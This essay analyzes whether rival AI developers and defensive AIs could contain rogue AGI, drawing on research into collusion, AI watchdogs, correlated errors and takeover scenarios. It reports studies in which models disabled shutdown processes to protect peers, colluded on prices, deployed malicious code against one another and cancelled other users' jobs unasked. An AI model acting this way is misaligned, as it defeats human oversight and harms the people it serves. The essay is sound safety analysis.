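In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that good AGIs (artificial general intelligences, meaning AIs that can do most of the thinking people can) would often fail to stop bad ones. Attackers may have the easier task, people may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act, the defenders may lack resources, and some threats may require preventing a bad AGI from existing at all. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or resilience would solve this. The remaining options are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, and Byrnes thinks they are unlikely to happen.

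The evidence from 2026 best supports the points about resources and trust. Glasswing clearly shows a shortage of people to check and repair code, which governments could reduce with money. On trust, Anthropic offered verified security professionals three levels of access to its models in October. In a test on 50 cybersecurity tasks, the safeguards at the basic defensive level still blocked 46. At the next level, for people authorized to test systems by attacking them, the safeguards blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards. Caution about misuse therefore holds back many ordinary defenders, but checking who they are can solve part of the problem.

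In another text, Byrnes writes that out-of-control AGIs could steal resources, manipulate people and start disasters, and would not need to get many people with different goals to agree. Max Ra, a reader on the Alignment Forum, questioned whether this would give them an overall advantage, since people would be very hostile to AIs that had not been verified as good or that turned out to lie, cheat and steal. A human maintainer did resist in the British test in July, rejecting an agent's malicious code. But hostility works only after people recognize the AI for what it is, and the agents at OpenAI went unrecognized for eleven days.

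### Defenders have to obey the law

A rogue AI can ignore the law, but the people who run a defensive AI are liable for what it does. A security company's AI can guard its customers' networks, but in most countries it can't legally break into a stranger's server to delete copies of a rogue system. Police can do more, though generally only in their own territory and after somebody has broken a law. An army that breaks into foreign computers risks starting a war. If a system gains power slowly through legal business, as in the slow takeover, the company, the police and the army may all lack grounds to act.

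Governments can reduce this handicap by allowing defenders to enter other people's machines. In April 2021 the US Justice Department announced that a court had let the FBI delete hackers' tools from hundreds of privately owned Microsoft Exchange email servers without first asking the owners. But the operation came about six weeks after Microsoft disclosed the software's flaws, which would be much too slow against copies that doubled every day or even every week. Courts could approve such operations in advance for defined emergencies, although careless use of these powers would also be dangerous.

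Defenders also benefit from operating legally. They can buy chips openly, hire people, share information with other companies and ask the owner of a server to switch it off. OpenAI did not need anyone's permission to shut down its own agents. The legal problem is worst when the server's owner can't be found or doesn't want to help.

### Is one lost field enough?

Another objection is that defenders have to hold every field if an attacker can take over by winning in just one. Suppose the fields are cybersecurity, biology, physical infrastructure, the economy, and the information people rely on. If defenders have a 95 percent chance of holding each one, and the outcomes are independent, their chance of holding all five is about 77 percent (0.95⁵). To raise that to 95 percent, they would need about a 99 percent chance in each.

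The outcomes probably wouldn't be independent. If the same strong AI defended every field, it might succeed or fail in all of them together, and the chance of holding every field could be as high as 0.95. If no two fields ever failed together, that chance would be 0.75, which is the worst case for these numbers. The figure that assumes independence is close to that. But the 0.95 chance assigned to each field is arbitrary, and nobody has a good estimate for any of them.

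A more important reply is that losing one field would rarely be enough for a takeover. People can restore a power grid after a cyberattack, and a rogue AI would still need people to run power stations and repair chips, at least until it had robots to do that work. Suppose losing a field leads to a takeover only one time in ten. The chance of avoiding takeover is then (1 − 0.05 × 0.1)⁵, or about 0.975. If losing a field leads to a takeover half the time, the chance is about 0.88.

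This reply works better against takeover than against irreparable harm, which the optimists promised to prevent. An engineered pandemic could kill millions of people without putting anyone in power. Losing one field can also lead to losing others, because an attacker who can break into any computer can then disrupt hospitals, steal money and spread false warnings. Cybersecurity and biology therefore each deserve more than a fifth of the weight, and defenders are weakest in biology.

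### How long defenders have

Defenders take time to catch up, so much depends on when attackers get a new capability. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she starts, like Narayanan and Kapoor, from the falling cost of matching any given level of ability. A government might be able to track who can build the strongest models, but preventing everyone from getting a particular capability, such as hacking a power grid, would become harder and more intrusive every year.

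Toner therefore prefers to use the interval to prepare. For cybersecurity, defenders could train the operators of power grids and water systems, build new AI abilities into ordinary security software before criminals get them, and plan how to recover from large attacks. For biology, they could extend the screening of DNA orders, monitor for outbreaks, and stockpile protective equipment. Toner wrote that the interval had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

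Developers can give defenders more time to prepare by holding a capability back for a while, and Toner supports limited efforts of this kind. Forecasters can also predict a dangerous capability before it arrives, so that defenders can start earlier. But Toner warns that defenders might still have too little time if AI advances very quickly, and is much less confident that the approach would help against AI systems that themselves try to take control.

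Glasswing gives a rough idea of how long a head start defenders might get. Anthropic began sharing Mythos Preview with defenders on April 7, 2026. Nine weeks later, on June 9, it announced a model of the same class for general use in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), although the public model's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker one. Open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, have recently been about four months behind the best closed models on average.

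Maintainers of open-source software would need far longer. Between May 22 and November 2 they fixed 532 of the reported flaws, or a little over three a day, while Anthropic reported about 21 a day. At their pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the 4,458 reports that had no known fix. The actual time is probably shorter, because some repairs go unannounced and some reports aren't worth acting on. Even a tenth of that time would be more than four months.

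### Would a register preserve the interval?

A register does not delay any release. In 2026 defenders got a head start because Anthropic chose to hold Mythos Preview back, when it thought no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. If Anthropic had published the model's weights in April and filed a truthful entry that day, it would have met every requirement in the registry designs of 2023 and 2024. With many developers near the frontier, the head start ends when the least cautious of them releases a comparable model.

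A register could still help with forecasting, Toner's other way to gain time, but only if developers had to test their models for hacking and biology abilities and file the results well before release. McKernon and colleagues' design requires neither, so officials could learn about a capability at nearly the same time as attackers.

Moving the deadline earlier would be a small change. A rule could require developers to test a model for a few specified abilities and notify the authority three months before release. That would give officials advance notice but no veto. It would also delay useful products and defenders' access to the new model. Giving selected defenders early access, as in Glasswing, reduces that problem, but others would still have to wait, including the schools and hospitals that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about.

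Narayanan and Kapoor do not oppose every such measure. They put voluntary testing before release low on their scale of extraordinary interventions, and think that if governments did it well, it could shift the balance toward defenders by giving them more time. They also argue that nonproliferation can gain only a few months, which makes investment in resilience urgent. Registration alone would not guarantee even that much time.

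## Does each extra developer add a check or another way to fail?

The optimists' fourth premise is that rival AI systems check one another more than they fail together. That would make defenders' job easier, and the companies have selfish reasons to make it true. A rogue system at one company could rob or sabotage the others, and a company that exposes a competitor's dangerous model may win some of its customers. Rivals also have the staff and compute to work out what a strange model is doing, which many governments lack.

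Rival developers sometimes check each other. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results. Anthropic reported that some of OpenAI's models were too willing to help with simulated misuse. But both companies had agreed to the tests, and neither could examine models the other kept in-house. No rival exposed the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and AISI. Companies also have a reason to keep quiet about a competitor's problems, since a scandal at one can bring stricter rules for all.

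### Setting AI systems to watch one another

AI systems could do some of the checking themselves. The main worry is that they would collude, secretly cooperating when they should expose one another. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that developers can prevent collusion through design. His essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* adapts that part of the report and lists conditions that help or disrupt collusion. The last column of the table applies these conditions to rival developers.

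| Condition | Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | Rival developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems that must join in | Few | Many | Few leading models, though each runs as thousands of copies |
| Effect of one defector | Small | Ruins the plan | Depends on the plan |
| Histories and goals | Similar | Different or opposed | Similar training, competing owners |
| Communication | Free | Limited to narrow channels | Agents have found hidden channels |
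| Decisions | Repeated and visible | One-off and hard to observe | Mostly repeated |
| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Withheld | Much of it is public |

Drexler thinks good engineering favors the disruptive conditions anyway. A careful designer would have several different systems propose answers and others criticize them, and any one critic could break up a conspiracy. But nobody designs the market among rival developers. Competition sets its conditions, including several that the table lists as making collusion easier.

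Skeptics also doubt the design itself. They argue that if twenty systems are much smarter than people and would all do better by cooperating than by informing on one another, the systems may find a way to cooperate that no human designer anticipated. Even systems with different goals could all gain by dividing power among themselves. Drexler's supporters answer that this argument assumes a cohesive group of schemers, whereas an AI critic with a narrow job and no memory of earlier rounds has little ability to conspire. Neither side has proved its case. The supporters' answer is more convincing for large collections of specialized systems than for a few powerful general agents, the kind of system leading developers now sell.

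Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, looked at what would make informing worthwhile. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They reason that an AI system with preferences will behave if

D > S × (1 − p) + C × p

where D is the value it places on behaving, S the value of succeeding at something forbidden, C the value of getting caught, and p the chance of getting caught. In their example, the developer trains a system to care only about a reward between 0 and 1. It gets at least 0.9 for behaving and 0 if caught, and success can bring it no more than 1. It then has no reason to misbehave as long as p is above 10 percent. A system that valued success at 10 would need a p above 91 percent.

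To raise p, Clymer and colleagues suggest an AI police force. A "watchdog" is rewarded for convincingly showing that another system, including another watchdog, attempted something unacceptable, and penalized for unjustified reports. The researchers point out that people must be able to verify the accusations, which gets harder as the systems get smarter, and that the watchdogs must not collude with the systems they watch. Training the systems to have unrelated goals would make collusion less attractive. Someone must also provide the rewards. A single developer can do that for its own systems, but nobody does it across companies.

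### Do AI systems report one another?

So far there is little sign that AI systems report each other unprompted. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026) found no evidence that any of OpenAI's agents had tried to report or stop the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents justified continuing by saying that their peers were doing it. Anderson adds that agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they were not a representative sample.

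*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that all eight models it tested sometimes acted to protect another model without being told to, for example by disabling a shutdown process. The models came from American and Chinese developers.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which agents colluded, contrary to the evident purpose of their instructions. Three to eight agents sold the same product, each instructed to maximize its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and even with no channel they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Limiting communication, one of Drexler's remedies, was not enough in these experiments.

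Agents also fight one another. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of one model each had orders to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at first about the others. They locked one another out of accounts and deployed self-replicating malicious code. Each agent was protecting its own task, and the fighting damaged the system they shared. This could be evidence that rival AIs will not automatically band together, but in 98 percent of runs with Mythos 5, the agents eventually made a truce.

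None of these experiments rewarded an agent for reporting misconduct, so they don't test the watchdog scheme. They suggest that developers would have to build checking in deliberately.

### When the checkers share a flaw

Even if AI checkers are honest, adding more helps only if they miss different things. Suppose five checkers each miss 10 percent of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, all five miss the same dangerous action once in 100,000 cases (0.1⁵). Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's misses come from one flaw that all five share, such as a gap in their training data. That flaw alone makes all five miss 1 percent of dangerous actions, so they all fail about a thousand times as often. A sixth checker with the same flaw would barely lower that rate.

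Engineers call this common-cause failure. The optimists' case depends on how many errors different models share, and the evidence suggests they share a lot.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, against the third expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, against 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed. That last finding weakens the case that each extra developer adds a check, because frontier developers make the most accurate models.

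Random guessing is a weak baseline, though. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people fall for the same ones. Some answer keys also contain errors, so two good models will both be marked wrong when they give the correct answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a fairer baseline, which accounts for how often the remaining models choose the same wrong answer to that question.

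*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The errors of each pair had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean they moved together exactly. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters' errors have an average correlation of r, averaging their forecasts is equivalent to averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. That is about 1.2 forecasters for the three models, with r = 0.77, and about 2.1 for three people with r = 0.2. Adding more models with the same average correlation would never raise the models' figure above 1.3. These models are old, but Kim and colleagues' finding about accuracy gives little reason to expect newer ones to differ more.

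In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four language models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems, and all four were wrong on 172 of them. If their errors had been independent, each model would have needed an error rate of about 49 percent, close to random guessing, to produce that many shared mistakes.

Similarity also makes a checker too generous to the model it is checking. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had models grade other models' answers without seeing the correct answers. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged that a smaller Qwen was right 71 percent of the time and that a Llama model from Meta was right 67 percent of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51 percent and the smaller Qwen scored 41 percent. Across nine judges, models whose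 mistakes resembled the judge's got higher marks, even after allowing for their accuracy. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes have become more alike as the models have improved.

AI systems' shared habits can affect their actions as well as their answers. In the road-choice experiment in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), people and AI agents received the same warning. The agents kept avoiding the emptier road, which left the whole group worse off. Of the 240 people, 129 averaged under 60 minutes, and no agent did. If officials sent one alert to every developer's defensive AI, the systems might all respond with the same mistake.

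A developer can reduce the shared part of the risk. Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family than the agents they watch. Human reviewers and simple barriers help more, since a barrier such as keeping a server offline isn't subject to a language model's blind spots. But rivalry can make models more alike, because a developer that trains on a competitor's answers to catch up may copy its errors. Registry filings could help officials spot this if developers had to disclose which other models' outputs they trained on.

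### When everyone leaves safety to somebody else

Having more checkers can also make each one check less. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams that used the same Claude model. Each team had one project manager and eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

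The two targets were incompatible by design. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so a program that caught 95 percent of cases had to treat at least 27 patients, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445. Each agent or team had to choose which target to miss, and teams chose to miss the sepsis target more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that teams caught was about 59 percentage points lower than for a single agent. With two weaker models, the gaps were one and five points. On a second task, a news recommender that had to trade off limiting misinformation against page views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. The size of a model's gap on one task therefore did not predict its size on the other.

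Srinivasan and colleagues then read the transcripts, with an AI model's help, to see why. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the job. They were less likely to test the finished program, notice the harm, or fix it when they did notice. These behaviors statistically explained 84 percent of the gap in the sepsis task, but the explanation was much weaker for the recommender. Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first and put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's code.

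Rival companies are not a team, so the setup in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) is closer to the world the optimists have in mind. Its agents worked for different users with different goals and had to share something, such as a clinic's calendar. In one setting, researchers' agents shared an overnight computing budget too small for everyone's jobs. With Claude Opus 5, one agent acting for all the users achieved 64 percent of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30 percent when they could message each other and 7 percent when they couldn't.

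As these groups grew, more agents did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 percent in groups of four to 10 percent in groups of sixteen. Agents that used OpenAI's or Alibaba's models often shut down or shrank other users' jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run. Clearer instructions sometimes solved the problem. In the clinic, they raised Opus 5 agents from 70.5 to 95.3 percent of the best possible result, above the 84.3 percent that a single agent achieved without the clearer instructions.

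These studies apply only partly to rival companies. All of Srinivasan and colleagues' agents ran on Claude models and worked toward a common goal. A company has its own staff, its own legal liability and a commercial reason to find fault with its competitors, so it should be less likely to ignore their misconduct. Paliskara and colleagues' agents had competing users, but they were asked to share resources, not to watch for misconduct. Neither study tested whether one company's AI would catch another's rogue system.

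The need for someone to take responsibility for the problem probably carries over. Each frontier developer is responsible for its own models, but none is responsible for noticing when agents from three companies start to cooperate. Registration lists the developers but doesn't give anyone that responsibility.

### More developers, more chances to fail

Each new developer can also cause a failure. Suppose every frontier developer has a 1 percent chance each year of a serious failure, such as losing control of a powerful system, and the failures are independent. With n developers, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 4.9 percent for five developers and 39.5 percent for fifty.

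The optimists would reply that a failure matters only if nobody contains it. The next table combines the two effects, assuming that all the other developers try to contain any failure and that each misses it 10 percent of the time. The misses are independent in the third column. In the fourth, a tenth of each developer's misses come from a flaw they all share, as with the five checkers.

| Developers | Yearly chance of at least one failure | Chance of one that nobody contains, if misses are independent | The same, with a shared flaw |
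|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.004% | 0.04% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.0005% | 0.05% |
| 20 | 18.2% | Almost zero | 0.2% |
| 50 | 39.5% | Almost zero | 0.5% |

If misses are independent, every extra developer makes the world safer. If some misses come from a shared flaw, the first few developers add valuable checks, but after the fourth, each newcomer mostly adds another way to fail. In that case, twenty developers are no safer than two. If half of the misses came from a shared flaw, three developers would be safest, and fifty would be more dangerous than one. This last comparison leaves out the separate danger that a single project could dominate everybody.

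These inputs are invented, and only the shape of the result matters. A small newcomer with weak models may add much less than 1 percent, and a careless one with strong models much more. Failures with a common cause would also happen together, making bad years rarer but worse. Clymer and colleagues warn that if AI systems misbehave at the same time, developers cannot learn from the first case and tighten their controls before the next.

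### The least cautious developer

One developer acting alone can cause some harms, most clearly by publishing a dangerous model's weights. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analyzed such decisions in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). They consider several well-meaning people who can each take an action alone, and who each do so if they think it will do more good than harm. Because their estimates contain errors, the most optimistic person may act even when everyone else correctly judges the action harmful.

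The risk of a harmful release can grow quickly with the number of developers, even if none of them is greedy or reckless. Suppose releasing a model would do 1 unit of net harm, and each developer's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 unit. A single developer wrongly concludes that release is beneficial about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 58 percent with five independent developers and 97 percent with twenty.

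Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which someone in this position should be less willing to act alone than their own judgment suggests. They might talk to the others first or go along with what most of them would do. This can be a mistake, since a lone actor is sometimes right and the cautious majority wrong. Having many developers also makes it more likely that somebody releases a useful model that the rest wrongly fear. But wrongly releasing a dangerous model is harder to correct than wrongly withholding a useful one, because another developer can release the useful model a month later, while nobody can take back the dangerous one.

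The curse is weaker if developers' judgments are similar, but this also makes them more likely to all be wrong at once. It is also weaker if developers know what the others have decided. Officials could use a register to tell a fifth developer that four others had held back a similar model, but only if developers had to register models they chose not to release.

Competition also tempts developers to cut corners. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a level of caution, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus caution wins. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is enmity.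 Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

In the version where no team knows any team's skill, including its own, each team wins with probability 1/n. Extra caution makes a win more valuable, so the expected gain is 1/n per unit of caution. It also lowers the chance of winning by 1/μ per unit, and losing reduces the team's payoff by s × e. The teams choose the level of caution at which the expected gain and loss are equal, s = μ/(n × e), or full caution if that comes to more than 1. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams are fully careful and there is no disaster. Four teams choose s = 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent, and with ten teams it is 80 percent.

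Extra teams usually raise the risk in the other versions too. The one exception is when each team knows only its own skill and enmity is very low. A few more teams can then reduce the risk, because the winner is likely to be more skilled and can be more cautious. At μ = 1 and e = 0.05, the risk falls from about 37 percent with two teams to 31 percent with five, then rises again as more teams join.

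In the model, information about teams' skill can raise the risk. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk is 50 percent if nobody knows anyone's skill and 67 percent if everybody knows everyone's, because a team that sees a close rival takes more chances. This is a reason to keep registry entries confidential, as McKernon and colleagues propose, although developers already learn a great deal about one another from public tests.

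The model assumes that one team wins everything, which the optimists deny. If coming second is still profitable, a developer has less reason to gamble. The model also leaves out courts and customers who avoid unsafe products. It therefore fits poorly unless the winner does take everything, or developers believe it will. A company that expects AI to speed up its own research may think a few months' lead will be decisive, and race to get it.

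### A balance that leaves people out

Even if the checks work and no AI system ever dominates the others, the balance of power might not include humans. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith breaks the path to catastrophe into six steps. The fifth is that misaligned systems gain enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and Carlsmith counts their combined power. Competing rogue systems could therefore meet that condition together, much as rival colonial powers dispossessed people while fighting among themselves.

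Carlsmith gave the steps probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent, each assuming the ones before it. They multiply to about 5 percent by 2070, an estimate Carlsmith later raised to more than 10 percent. Invited reviewers' estimates ranged from far below 1 percent to more than 75 percent, so the argument is more useful for finding where people disagree than for settling how likely the outcome is. The optimists' best reply, which concerns the fifth step, is that people are part of the balance of power if some of the competing systems serve them faithfully, and that rogue systems fighting one another may need human allies.

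Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described a version without any rogue system in a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. Companies hand their management over to AI, one after another, because any company that keeps human managers falls behind. The automated companies trade mostly with each other, and faster than people can follow. Regulators can't tell whether the economy still serves human needs, and the companies gradually use up the land, water and air that people depend on. Critch argues that replacing any one company or AI would change nothing, because competition would push its successor in the same direction.

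Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disputed this in the comments on the post. He argued that if each company's AI served its owners, it would warn them what was coming and they would use their wealth to prevent it, so Critch's story requires a failure of alignment. But the owners might understand the danger and still be unable to stop, since a company that slows down alone loses its market to the others. People have taken decades to limit carbon emissions under similar pressure, even with much more time to think about it.

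*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes the argument about society as a whole. Governments, firms and cultures have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. If AI can do most of that work, institutions lose a reason to care what people want, even if the laws stay the same. A state that gets its revenue from taxing AI companies has less need to keep its citizens content, as is already the case in some oil-rich states. The effects reinforce each other, since companies that no longer depend on workers can use their money to influence governments that no longer depend on taxpayers.

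One reply is that people don't have to be useful to keep power. Retired people do little paid work but still vote, own property and get pensions. Faithful AI advisers could also help ordinary citizens notice the shift and organize against it. Kulveit and colleagues worry that nobody knows how well those rights would last in a society that didn't need most of its people, because they have always existed in societies that did.

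## What would stricter control cost, and would it work better?

Registration can be a poor safeguard and still be the best one available if every stricter measure does more harm than it prevents. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute makes the fullest recent case that stricter measures do. The essay responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed that AI was changing the job market slowly but considered its dangers abnormal because even developers don't know what risks will emerge from their models. Thompson thought this justified "extraordinary" rules that stop companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous.

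Thompson did not define the word, so Narayanan and Kapoor did. An intervention is more extraordinary the more of these marks it has:

- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of harm that officials expect and not harm that has happened. This counts for more when a less restrictive measure could deal with the same risk.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm. If a government blocks a model because criminals might misuse it, the company and its law-abiding customers pay.
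- It bypasses normal governance, for example through an emergency declaration or executive order, and so avoids democratic accountability.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't reject every measure that has one of these marks, but they want a stronger justification for each one. By this test, a licensing law passed by a legislature after public debate is less extraordinary than the same license imposed by decree, and audits are less extraordinary than either. They list transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers as measures that both sides of the debate already support. Their essay is therefore a case against the stricter forms of oversight, but it gives no reason to stop at the weakest one.

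### A few months, at a rising price

They mainly criticize nonproliferation, which they call brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. Keeping nuclear weapons scarce has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It has worked fairly well because a bomb needs enriched uranium or something equally hard to get. They think AI has no such chokepoint. They accept American export controls on chips as a modest measure, but open-weight models and paid online access spread the capabilities within months anyway.

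To gain more than a few months of delay, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then online access, and then perhaps what researchers may publish. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of control to say in advance where they would stop. They also expect calls for control to return with each powerful new digital technology, which would turn an emergency measure into a permanent expansion of state power.

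Their best historical example is encryption. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that all such software give officials a way in, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled these restrictions back, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The example shows that governments can badly misjudge a technology. But encryption is mainly a defensive tool, so it is weaker evidence about a model that might help somebody make a pathogen.

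They prefer resilience instead. When worms spread through the early internet, companies paid people to report flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and got better at installing fixes, without anyone restricting computers. Such defenses don't all fail at once, whereas keeping advanced AI scarce could stop working suddenly if somebody found a much cheaper way to train models.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have invested little in resilience. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they say the American government has accumulated too many veto points and procedures to do this well. But a president can act alone against a few AI companies, and this feels fair because those companies create the risk.

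That admission weakens the comparison. Resilience as Narayanan and Kapoor describe it may well work better than nonproliferation as governments would practice it, but a government that can't fund hospital cybersecurity doesn't have that option yet. The same government would also license clumsily, so the admission doesn't settle the matter in favor of control. It does make the few months more valuable, if somebody uses them. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

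### Does this apply to rogue AI?

The essay is mainly about misuse, and several of its arguments change if the danger is the AI system itself.

The argument about timing changes most when the danger is a rogue AI rather than criminal misuse. Keeping a capability from criminals works only until somebody publishes it. A rogue AI, however, may well appear first inside a leading laboratory, before anyone else has a comparable model. A safety check there addresses the danger where it arises, and a rival's open-weight release four months later doesn't undo that. The rival could have the same accident, so the rule has to cover the rival too. For now, that means covering a few companies with very large data centers. Their number will grow as training gets cheaper, which will strengthen Narayanan and Kapoor's objection.

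Responsibility also changes when a developer's own agents cause the harm. A developer is at most a careless supplier when a criminal misuses its model, but if its agents break into another company, as OpenAI's did, there may be no other culprit. Rules about how laboratories train and contain their systems would then fall on the people directly responsible, so one of the three marks would mostly disappear. The precautionary mark remains, though it has been weaker since the incidents of 2026.

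Some defenses against human attackers would also work against a rogue AI. A well-defended hospital can resist either one, and companies can screen DNA orders without knowing whether a person or an AI placed them. But recovery depends on the attack ending, and a system trying to stay in control would also attack whatever people were using to recover. The essay is therefore a good argument against trying to permanently keep most people from having AI, but a much weaker one against supervising the few laboratories that build the strongest systems.

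### What if some inventions are too dangerous to spread?

Resilience also depends on defenders being able to cope with whatever people invent. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom questions whether they can. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He thinks people were lucky that nuclear weapons need several kilograms of material that is very hard to make. If a battery, some metal and a sheet of glass had been enough, governments might have had to confiscate glass and raid homes, and many cities would probably have been destroyed anyway.

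Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve its most serious coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people willing to destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over ten years.

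The risk of an attack grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose one person in a million would attempt mass murder in a given year if they had the means. If 1,000 people have the means, the yearly chance of an attempt is about 0.1 percent. If a million do, it is about 63 percent. If a hundred million do, there are about a hundred attempts a year, and about one succeeds even if defenses stop 99 percent of them. Whether society can absorb one successful attack a year depends on its scale, which could range from destroying a building to starting a pandemic.

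Bostrom describes other vulnerabilities besides easy mass destruction. Powerful actors may have strong incentives to do something devastating, such as striking first. Many people may each do a little damage that adds up, as with climate change. Or a technology may carry a hidden risk that even careful, well-coordinated people would miss. In 1954, American scientists expected a bomb test to yield 6 megatons and got 15 because they had misjudged how one ingredient would react.

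If a laboratory built a rogue AI without seeing the danger, that would be an accident of this kind. If it suspected the danger but went ahead because a rival might get there first, the problem would be its incentives, which better science alone would not fix.

Bostrom's general remedy is extreme. He thinks stopping technological progress would be unrealistic and itself a catastrophe, so the remaining options are very effective preventive policing and global governance. For the worst cases, he has in mind real-time worldwide surveillance. He says it is an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A commenter in the forum discussion *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* quotes his view that the case for surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis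 is true.

His narrower proposals are much easier to accept. They include background checks for staff at some biology laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. These overlap with Narayanan and Kapoor's advice on biology to guard laboratories rather than restrict AI. The two sides disagree about cases where the dangerous step needs only a computer.

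### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also restrain one another without a central authority. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might secretly spoil its training runs, attack its computers or, at the extreme, bomb its data centers.

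Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals have a motive to act against a state's AI project whether it fails or succeeds. If the state loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, the others may be at its mercy. They think this already roughly describes the relationship between the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they want states to agree on clear steps of escalation, build data centers far from cities and let rivals see into them. They also propose nonproliferation measures aimed at terrorists, such as tracking chips, protecting model weights and having companies block malicious use.

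This applies the optimists' idea that rivals check one another to governments instead of companies, and adds real penalties. It might also burden developers little in ordinary times, but it raises the risk of war. Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish the launch of a weapon, which is hard to mistake for anything else. Under this approach, states would punish research, and they could easily disagree about whether a project had crossed the line.

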